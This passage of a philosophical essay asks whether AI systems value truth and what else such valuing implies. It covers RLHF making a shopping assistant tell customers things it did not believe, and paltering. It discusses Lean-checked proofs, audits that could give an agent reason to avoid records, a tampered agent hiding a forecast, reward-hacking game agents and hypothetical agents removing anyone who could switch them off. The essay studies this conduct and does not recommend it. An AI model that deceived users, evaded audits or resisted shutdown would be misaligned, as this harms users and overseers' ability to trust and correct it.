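Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation between its beliefs and claims is r. If claims closely follow beliefs, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. A model that consistently lies also scores near 0, because r is then near −1. If claims are unrelated to beliefs, the index is 1. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

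But a low correlation doesn't always show indifference. Suppose customers with allergies ask a waiter whether dishes are free of nuts, and his confidence that they are is spread evenly from 0 to 1. He says yes only when he is at least 95% sure, and no otherwise. Then μ₁ is 0.975, μ₀ is 0.475, σ is about 0.29 and q is 0.05, so r is about 0.38 and his index is 0.62. A second waiter with the same spread of confidence says yes whenever he thinks a dish is more likely than not to be safe. His index is only 0.13, although he will say yes to a dish that he thinks is 49% likely to contain nuts. The first waiter looks far more indifferent because he is more careful about when he says yes.

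Mixed motives can also hide a close interest in the truth. A double agent might send accurate reports to one government and the opposite to another. Across all her reports, the correlation is zero and her index is 1, even though she has to know the truth to write each one.

The shopping results don't depend on the index alone. After training, the model claimed that the feature was present in 97.8% of cases where it was present, 84.5% where the model had no information, and 67.9% where it was absent. If the model had become completely indifferent to the truth, these rates would be equal. They still varied with the facts, but much less than before training. Liang and colleagues found that the model's measured beliefs had not become much less accurate, so it seems to have lost some of its commitment to reporting the truth while still having access to it. But they measured those beliefs through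 multiple-choice answers, which are also model outputs and don't give the independent view that a good probe might.

RLHF also increased paltering, in which a speaker uses true statements to mislead, for instance by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Liang and colleagues treat this as a form of bullshit, but a palterer can't be indifferent to truth, because she has to choose true statements. The evidence for this increase is also weaker, because another LLM labelled the statements, and people asked to label the same kinds of speech agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

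This experiment bears most directly on truth as a regulator of what a system tells people, but also on truth as a motive. A model that can answer correctly when asked directly, but tells a shopper something else, does not want her to have the truth more than it wants, or acts as if it wants, her approval. The training was unusually one-sided because it rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could discover that their phones lacked 5G. The models were also small and are now old. But instructions can produce this effect too. When Liang and colleagues told larger models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both made many more claims without evidence.

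DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, thinks we needn't attribute any attitude to the model. He says the indifference lies in RLHF itself, which rewards answers for sounding confident and helpful, and calls the outcome "bullshit without bullshitter". That fits the shopping assistant well. He goes too far when he claims that truth makes no difference to the reward, because raters can often check answers, as the engineer can when the debugging agent suggests a fix. DeVilling also shows why a system could have well-calibrated beliefs and still mislead. If it is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and 35 are right, its confidence matches its accuracy, but a user who reads 50 flat assertions can't tell that he should doubt any of them.

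### Who keeps a proof honest?

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, such as Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports from the repository.

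The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error in an argument that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

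Independent assessment has only started. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal check.

The Lean proofs are excellent evidence that the theorems are true, but they reveal less about the model. If one program wrote millions of proofs at random and a second passed on only those that Lean accepted, a mathematician would receive only valid proofs, even though the first program had no tendency to get anything right. OpenAI's model obviously does much better than chance. But to learn how well truth regulates its answers when nothing is checking them, one would have to examine the proofs that have no Lean version.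 Mathematicians could pick fifty of these at random and count the serious errors. The seventeen manuscripts that OpenAI has withdrawn or revised don't provide an error rate, because experts are still working through the others.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would be just as informative. If the model usually reported that it was stuck, it was keeping track of whether it had a proof. If it usually wrote a confident but false proof, OpenAI was keeping track for it by filtering those proofs out. A much smaller test avoids this selection, because in February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a research-level challenge. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts found a mistake in one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about, and after their feedback OpenAI considered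 at least five of the attempts likely to be correct.

A system that relies on a checker may still hold a norm of truth itself. If an agent runs Lean, reads the error message and repairs the faulty step, Lean plays the same role as the memory monitor in the debugging agent's search. There, the agent, not the monitor, was looking for the cause of the crash. Similarly, the drug researcher who needed a statistician to keep her honest was still inquiring. What matters is how the agent responds when it could satisfy the checker without solving the problem.

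A formal proof can be valid without proving the claim it was meant to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. An agent might translate it into Lean as a claim about even numbers below 100 and prove that. Lean would accept the proof because every step is valid, but the conjecture would remain unproven. Some systems translate problems from ordinary language into Lean themselves and then prove them, so a human reader has to compare the formal statement with the original problem or trust that the translation is faithful. One such system is AxiomProver, the subject of Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Its makers say that five leading journals have accepted its proofs, together with articles by human authors.

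OpenAI described a similar division of labour for an earlier set of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It says that its system produced the arguments, while its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs, and that the staff take responsibility for their correctness. So people answered for the truth of the results, as Schlangen thought the organisation that deploys a system must.

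A correct proof may still leave an inquiry unfinished. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If Buckareff is right that inquiry aims at understanding, the manuscript has barely advanced that colleague's inquiry, even if the proof is valid.

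Most inquiries also have no equivalent of Lean. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean verifies a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. A standard calculation of whether a new battery material would be stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer. Making the material can take months, and chemists then have to interpret the result. The paper shares two authors with the study of ignored evidence and draws on it, so it isn't independent support for that study's conclusions. But its point about checking is hard to dispute, and it explains why a system can do very well in mathematics and still handle evidence about a precipitate carelessly.

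### Writing the norm down

Where no quick check exists, developers can try to write the norm down and train a system to follow it. Anthropic introduced this method as Constitutional AI, and its constitution includes principles about honesty. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise sets out how the company wants its models to behave. DeVilling accepts that Anthropic made truthfulness one of its principles, but thinks human ratings still favoured helpful answers over true ones. He relies on work from 2022, so his account may be out of date.

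Zhang and Li tested models from both companies, and all of them sometimes kept an answer that the data contradicted. Written principles evidently don't guarantee that a system will follow the evidence, though they may still have helped. To find out, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one with the principles and one without, and give both the same reversed data.

We have better evidence about instructions in a prompt. Zhang and Li asked their two LLM graders to judge whether an answer rested on the data, not whether it matched the key. With the ordinary instructions, a grader scored an agent that followed reversed evidence above one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. With the new instructions, it did so over 70% of the time. The graders still gave some credit to answers whose evidence had disappeared. This sensitivity to instructions also makes them an uncertain safeguard,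 as Liang and colleagues found when they asked models to serve a company as well as the user.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism*, by Michele Loi of the University of Milan, examines whether an AI system should consider who is making an argument when evaluating it. A general instruction to seek truth leaves this open, since a truth-seeker could plausibly give either answer. In an exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 gave both. At the end of one conversation, it wrote that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning and evidence, whoever makes it. At the end of another, in which its ratings had varied widely with the supposed author, it wrote that considering the source was important.

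Loi then ran a preregistered study, publishing his plan before collecting the data. He gave five chat systems and one specialised evaluator identical arguments under different names and collected 2,976 ratings. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were almost the same under the two names, at 0.742 and 0.721. A simple preference for Republicans would have raised the ratings of both arguments. The model seems to have marked the first argument down partly because it was an odd thing for CODEPINK to say, although the study can't rule out other explanations.

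Loi thinks it would be a mistake to ignore sources altogether. A proof is valid whoever wrote it, but most claims are testimony that a reader can't check. When a tobacco executive admits that smoking is harmful, the admission is more credible because it goes against his interests. Loi therefore thinks a system should assess separately whether the source really made the argument, how reliable the source is and how good the argument is. GPT-6 Sol's doubt that CODEPINK wrote the argument may have been justified, but that doubt is not evidence that the argument is weak.

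He proposes eight principles for how AI systems should reason, along with four habits of attention for judging sources. Several of the principles concern the failures seen in these experiments. Calibration would rule out DeVilling's 50 flat assertions. Revisability means that a system should change its mind for good reasons but not under social pressure alone. Provenance means that it should distinguish what it remembers from training, what it infers and what it found in the material in front of it.

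An agent that followed the provenance principle could have answered the question about endothelial cells without choosing between its memory and the data. It would have written that PECAM1 is the usual marker, that it knew this from training, and that the gene was missing from the file. Loi leaves open whether developers can train systems to follow such principles. The agents seem to already have much of the skill they would need, since they followed the data in 93% of runs when the genes were anonymised and they could not recognise the names.

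## If an AI system values truth, what else must it value?

Suppose a company trained an agent that followed the evidence regardless of who was paying or what they hoped to hear. The engineer could rely on its bug reports, and the auction house on its dates. Step 4 of the argument is the further inference that an agent that values truth will also have other tendencies, such as refusing to deceive people. Whether this follows depends partly on why the agent values truth, and the simplest reason for valuing truth is that it helps to get other things.

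### Looking before you leap

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people prefer to act on more evidence. Someone betting on a horse may know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or she may know many other facts about the race. Ayer was criticising a theory of probability on which the horse's chance of winning is always relative to a body of evidence, and the probability relative to each body of evidence is equally correct. The theory therefore can't explain why she should use the larger body of evidence when she bets.

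Ten years later the statistician I. J. Good answered with a short proof, which Torsell (2024) sets out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. If gathering evidence requires no resources, a rational agent can always expect to do at least as well by gathering it before acting. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

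Good's proof compares two plans. The agent can choose now, picking the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much she would want each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. Or she can first find out which of several results, E₁, E₂ and so on, an experiment gives, and then choose. Good proved that

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) u(a, Hᵢ) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) u(a, Hᵢ)

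Here H₁, H₂, … are the hypotheses she is unsure about, P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) is her probability for Hᵢ after seeing result Eₖ, and u(a, Hᵢ) is the utility of act a if Hᵢ is true. On the left she can choose a different act after each result, while on the right she has to choose one act for every result. The extra freedom can't lower her average utility, because she could still choose the same act every time. She expects to do strictly better unless one act would be best whatever the experiment showed.

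Suppose an AI agent decides where a farm plants its barley. The low field yields 10 tonnes in a dry spring and nothing if the river floods. The hill yields 4 tonnes either way. Floods and dry springs are equally likely, so without a forecast the agent plants the low field and averages 5 tonnes a year. With a perfect forecast, it plants the low field in dry years and the hill in flood years, and averages 7 tonnes.

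Suppose someone has tampered with a second agent so that it wants the smallest possible harvest. Its score is 10 minus the number of tonnes harvested.

| | Dry spring | Flood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a large harvest: low field | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wants a large harvest: hill | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wants a large harvest: best choice with forecast | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Wants a small harvest: low field | 0 | 10 | 5 |
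| Wants a small harvest: hill | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wants a small harvest: best choice with forecast | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The forecast is worth 2 points to both agents. A farmer who watched them check it every morning would see two equally conscientious inquirers and could tell them apart only when they planted. She could not infer from their desire for accurate information whether they wanted her to have a good harvest.

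An agent's questions can reveal some of what it cares about. Neither agent would seek the forecast if it didn't care about the harvest, because someone who wants information only as a means has no use for it unless it could change a decision. So the farmer could infer that both agents care about the harvest in some way. But a question may not reveal the purpose behind it. A person who asks when a house will be empty, for example, may be planning a burglary or a surprise party.

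### When an agent would rather not know

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow spell out Good's assumptions. Looking must not cost money, take time or close off other opportunities. The agent must choose by expected utility, revise her beliefs by the standard rule of probability, and expect to keep doing both. Looking also must not affect the events that determine whether her act succeeds.

They think these assumptions can fail. Imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. When you look, you can tell where it points only to within one step. Somebody offers you two bets, one on odd and one on even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if you win. If the hand is at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so you bet on even and lose, because 53 is odd. You would lose this way wherever the hand pointed,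 so you would do better not to look. The example depends on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is.

Other exceptions are more familiar. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She could first find out who the villain is, but that would spoil the novel for her, so she is right to choose without knowing.

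For AI systems, the exceptions that matter most involve other people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a note to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), says that the usual model of the value of information assumes that other agents can't see inside the agent that has the information. The meal-kit agent wants to please the manager, who chose the delivery firm. Suppose auditors can read everything the agent looks at. If it learns that late deliveries drive customers away, it must either annoy the manager or risk being caught in a lie, so it may do best never to open the delivery records. Executives sometimes protect themselves in the same way, by asking staff not to tell them things. An agent that values truth only as a means may therefore avoid it in just the cases where the company most needs it, and an audit meant to keep the agent honest could give it a reason not to look for problems.

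Good's theorem also concerns only the agent's own evidence, and an agent can want to know the truth without refusing to deceive people. The agent that wants a small harvest has reason to read the forecast and to hide it from the farmer, who would otherwise ask why it was planting the low field before a flood.

### Digits and paperclips

Bostrom states this problem in general form in his orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, for example, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

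Bostrom pairs this with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. To think better, he says, agents will tend to value many kinds of information, but he doesn't claim they will want all of it. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer has much use for.

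Bostrom's best-known examples of strange goals also show that valuing truth can give an agent reason to seek ever more resources. One agent wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. It wants the right digits for their own sake, so on this question it values truth in the most demanding sense. In many situations, it would also have reason to acquire unlimited resources for its calculations and to remove anyone who might switch it off. Another agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake, because it has no other goal and values any increase in certainty. It could use every resource it can get to check the count.

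These agents show only what is possible. Cooper (2022) criticizes people for moving from the claim that high intelligence could go with almost any motive to the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between them. The same distinction applies to truth and other values. LLMs learn from text by people, many of whom value both honesty and kindness, so a model that picked up one might well pick up the other. Whether it does would depend on how people write and how developers train their models, so we would need experiments to find out and couldn't work it out from the idea of valuing truth.

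### Would a curious AI keep us around?

In an April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, Elon Musk said that he would build an AI that sought truth as far as possible and tried to understand the universe. He thought this might be the best path to safety, since such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe".

This argument relies on the AI's interest in people to protect them, but a system could seek truth without that interest. Bostrom's calculator, for example, investigates only pi. Musk could reply that he means a broader curiosity, but that isn't obviously safer. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men in Alabama who had syphilis to learn what the disease did if untreated, and it kept withholding treatment after penicillin became the standard cure. The men went untreated because the researchers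 were interested in studying them. An AI that wanted to know how people respond to famine would have a reason to cause one. It might also lose interest in people once it had learned enough, or decide that it needed only a few thousand of them to study.

Musk still says that "AI should be maximally truth-seeking", according to a social-media post reproduced by Huffman (2026) in *Speak of "Safety", but Mean "Control"*. The post's author agrees, because truth-seeking will help to cure cancer and end poverty. But the author also concedes that nobody can fully guarantee that an AI seeks truth, and advises people to ask Musk's chatbot Grok about facts rather than values, because its answers about facts are less likely to be biased. This advice is odd if seeking truth is supposed to lead a system to the right values.

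Musk's other recent statements put less weight on the safety of curious machines. According to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, he told employees of Cursor, a coding company he had bought, that humanity will be unable to control AI, so his own company should build technology to control it automatically before its rivals do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of his reason for needing to build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things*, calls Musk's ideas about setting goals for AI "confused at best". He also thinks Musk has decided that the future will be all right as long as AIs are conscious and intelligent, whether or not humans survive. If that is Musk's view, a truth-seeking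 AI could turn out as he hopes and still not be safe in the sense most people care about.

### The true, the beautiful and the good

In the LessWrong post *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods*, Zsolt Tanko bases his argument on what any superintelligence would need, not on whether it would find people interesting. He was replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence's goals would be alien to us. Tanko accepts that nobody can predict the details, but he thinks any superintelligence would be drawn to three values, much as ice in hot water melts whatever path each molecule takes.

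Tanko argues that a superintelligence would value beauty and goodness as well as truth. He includes beauty because he thinks it is a reliable guide to what works. An elegant theory is usually simpler to represent and applies to more cases, so a system that wanted to improve its own thinking would learn to look for elegance. He includes goodness because a superintelligence has to keep itself going, so some things are good for it and others are bad. It must represent this difference, and Tanko thinks the resulting idea of goodness would shape how it understood everything else.

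The last argument uses the word "good" in two different senses. Electricity would be good for a superintelligence the way sunlight is good for a tomato plant. That gives the superintelligence a reason to protect its power supply, but no reason to care about what is good for anyone else. Beauty raises a milder version of the same problem, because the simplest design for a paperclip factory might be very elegant and still leave no room for a town.

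Tanko granted a commenter that such values could be called useful means, and added that truth, beauty and goodness are among the more basic goals that all agents find useful. But in the post itself, he denies that a superintelligence's goodness would be merely instrumental. He argues that human goodness grew out of the same need to survive, and we don't think people are good only as a means.

This is Tanko's best argument, but human goodness had other sources too. People spend years depending on their parents, and they live among others of roughly equal strength, who can help them or retaliate. A superintelligence might have had neither experience. Tanko adds that as people become richer and more secure, they worry more about animals and the environment, and he expects a superintelligence to be more secure still. But rich countries also built factory farms, so security doesn't reliably make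 the powerful kind to the weak. Tanko also says he makes no claim about how a superintelligence would act on its values in a particular situation, which is what the engineer and the auction manager needed to know.

### What arguing presupposes

The philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed discourse ethics, the view that the practice of argument involves moral commitments. In Habermas's version, as Monti (2026) explains in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, a competent speaker who asserts something claims that it is true, that it is appropriate to say and that she means it. She expects that, under suitable conditions, everyone she is talking to could accept these claims. Even a liar relies on this expectation, since nobody would believe her otherwise. Habermas concludes that a norm is valid only if everyone could approve of it as a participant in a practical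 discussion.

One could argue that valuing truth requires valuing other things too. A person who really wants the truth must expose her opinions to criticism. She can't do this seriously while threatening her critics or lying to them, so she has to treat them as equals whose objections count. If this is right, the search for truth requires honesty and some respect for others.

This is partly right, because a scientist who silences her critics is likely to miss her mistakes. But she may again value listening to them only as a means to an end. The debugging agent learned more from Tuesday's log than from anything the engineer thought, and a system that could test its own guesses would need critics less than any scientist does. Habermas himself distinguishes communicative action, which aims at mutual understanding, from strategic action, which uses whatever means achieve a given end. The factory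 owner's advocate acts strategically in court. She leads the judge to expect sincerity and perhaps deserves blame for betraying that expectation, but it doesn't follow that she wants to be sincere.

Monti also argues that LLM chatbots aren't communicative agents in Habermas's sense. His reasons are that their claims about the world derive from their training text, that they have no social relationships that would make a remark appropriate, and that they have no inner states to be sincere about. His first reason is weaker for an agent that runs tests and reads the results. The other two are harder to answer. If he is right, discourse ethics gives no reason to expect moral commitments from these systems, however well they argue. Hernandez Flowerman's view of belief created a similar difficulty.

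### Can an intelligent system keep a foolish goal?

Even a system that argued with nobody might ask itself whether its goals were worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this possibility against a common argument that superintelligence threatens human existence. Its premises are that a superintelligence would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They reply that these premises rely on different ideas of intelligence. A system would need general intelligence to escape our control, but the second premise holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. People can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a system that surpassed them in general intelligence could ask this too. If its goal were to make paperclips, it might then see that this wasn't worth destroying a planet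 for. Müller and Cannon accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could still cause very serious damage.

Dung answers in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a motive to change it. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips will evaluate any proposal by how many paperclips would result, including a proposal to give up that goal. Elsewhere, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win and has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might then join the other side and make his team less likely to win.

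People do sometimes revise what they want most. Dung suggests that their real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which they don't revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. A better explanation is that people have many final goals and can criticise one in light of another. A father who values both his career and his children may come to care less about his career. Dung's argument is strongest for a system with a single goal, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have just one. Bostrom adds that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent moved by compassion. Such a system would have a reason to change, but that reason would come from a value other than truth.

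Dung also offers evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain as much reward as possible. Developers can train a system to become excellent at earning almost any reward they specify. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points forever by moving in circles instead of playing as the designers intended. This evidence supports the orthogonality thesis if the reward determines what the system wants. Dung admits that nobody knows whether developers could produce much broader abilities with whichever reward they chose.

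Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, thinks the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may develop together. If they do, developers might find it hard to build a very intelligent system that lacked moral sensitivity. Railton supports this partly with evidence that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. His hypothesis is about how learning works, so it could be true of some training methods and false of others. Dung's distinction still applies, because a system might be very sensitive to what hurts people and use that sensitivity to hurt them.

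Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, would deny that such a system was really intelligent, since it wouldn't do what there was good reason to do. They recommend that designers build machines that consider which ends are good, which may be sound advice. But a company whose capable machine does harm has the same problem whether or not the machine counts as intelligent, and designers wouldn't need the advice if every capable system already considered which ends are good.

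### Wanting the moral truth

A system that valued truth might reach good values by discovering that they are good. If it is true that cruelty is wrong, then a system that wanted the truth could find this out and stop being cruel. For this to work, there must be moral truths, the system must be able to find them, and finding them must motivate it to act on them.

The system must also look for moral truths. If it values truth only as a means, Good's theorem gives it no reason to do so. A paperclip maker benefits from knowing what people believe is wrong, because this helps it predict who will try to stop it. But whether those beliefs are correct will never change what it does, so that information has no value to it. A system that values truth for its own sake on only one question, such as the digits of pi, also has no reason to look for moral truths. Only a system with a fairly general love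 of truth would have a reason to look.

Dung considers moral internalism, which would supply the missing link between moral knowledge and action. According to its strong form, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to reject internalism.

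Dung then argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect anyone. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on our duties to strangers yet feel no inclination to help any. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to help, perhaps because he doesn't fully grasp what "ought" means. So if a superintelligence declared that killing was wrong and then killed everybody, they would conclude that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

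An internalist could object that this superintelligence is missing a truth, and that if it wanted every truth, it would want to grasp this one properly and would then come to care. But the system could foresee that change and avoid it, as someone who enjoys meat may decline to visit a slaughterhouse because she suspects she would come out a vegetarian. If it was learning a great deal from cruel experiments, it would know that fully grasping their cruelty would make it stop, and that it would then lose everything the remaining experiments could teach it. Its love of truth might therefore give it a reason to avoid this one.

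### Do moral truths fit together?

A system that did look for moral truths might find them harder to work out than truths about the physical world. Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world". Amodei was explaining how models could learn from text that contains gaps and mistakes. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so a model that has read only the first fact can infer the second. It can also notice when a claim conflicts with other facts, just as a detective can notice that several witnesses are telling the same false story when it eventually conflicts with something she has established for certain.

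Queloz doubts that truths about values form a web like this. Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, hold that there are many distinct values, which often conflict and can't be measured against one another on a common scale. Someone whose beliefs about geography conflict has made a mistake, but someone who finds that loyalty requires her to protect a friend and honesty requires her to report him may have made none. Whichever she chooses, she may rightly regret what she gave up. A model therefore can't fill in missing moral truths by working out what would fit best with the others, or treat every conflict in its training text as an error to remove.

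Queloz presents this as a consequence of pluralism, which many philosophers reject. Utilitarians, for example, hold that only well-being is valuable in itself. Even for pluralists, the contrast with geography may be less stark than it seems. The claims "loyalty counts against reporting him" and "honesty counts in favour" are consistent, as Queloz's own way of stating such conflicts suggests, but we lack a rule for getting from them to a decision.

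That gap matters a great deal for step 4. Suppose the auction house's system has learned every moral truth and cares about all of them. A widow asks it to date a chair that her husband always said had belonged to his great-grandmother. The joints show that it was made in 1985. She isn't selling it. Honesty favours telling her bluntly, while kindness favours saying less. If the pluralists are right, there may be no further truth that determines how much each consideration should count. Queloz argues that such judgements of importance fall to whoever has to act, and that people can't hand them over to a machine. But a system that answers such questions by itself settles how much kindness counts every time it replies, and the people who trained it have probably influenced that more than any moral truth has.

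### What valuing brings with it

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on any other day. He makes no factual mistake, since he knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thought the man was irrational. Bostrom can agree, because by intelligence he means only skill at planning, and the man could still be brilliant at that.

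The philosopher Sharon Street holds that what anyone has reason to do depends on what she already values. On her view, valuing comes with some constraints, since nobody really values a goal if she fully understands what it takes to achieve it and is completely indifferent to doing so. But these constraints don't supply any particular goals, which have to come from upbringing, evolution or some other source. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, might be making no mistake about his reasons, though she thinks he would be very unlike any human being we have met.

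Korsgaard would disagree, since she thinks that agency itself commits us to morality, though Enoch raised his shmagent objection against arguments of that kind. But if she is right, valuing truth has no special role, because an agent that valued only postage stamps would be equally bound by morality.

If Street is right, a system that loves truth must also value whatever the search for truth requires, but it need not share our other values. Suppose a system runs a laboratory and wants to know, for its own sake, how a certain protein folds. It has to care whether the microscope works, whether its assistants have recorded their results honestly, and whether the electricity will stay on, but it need not care what happens to the laboratory's mice.
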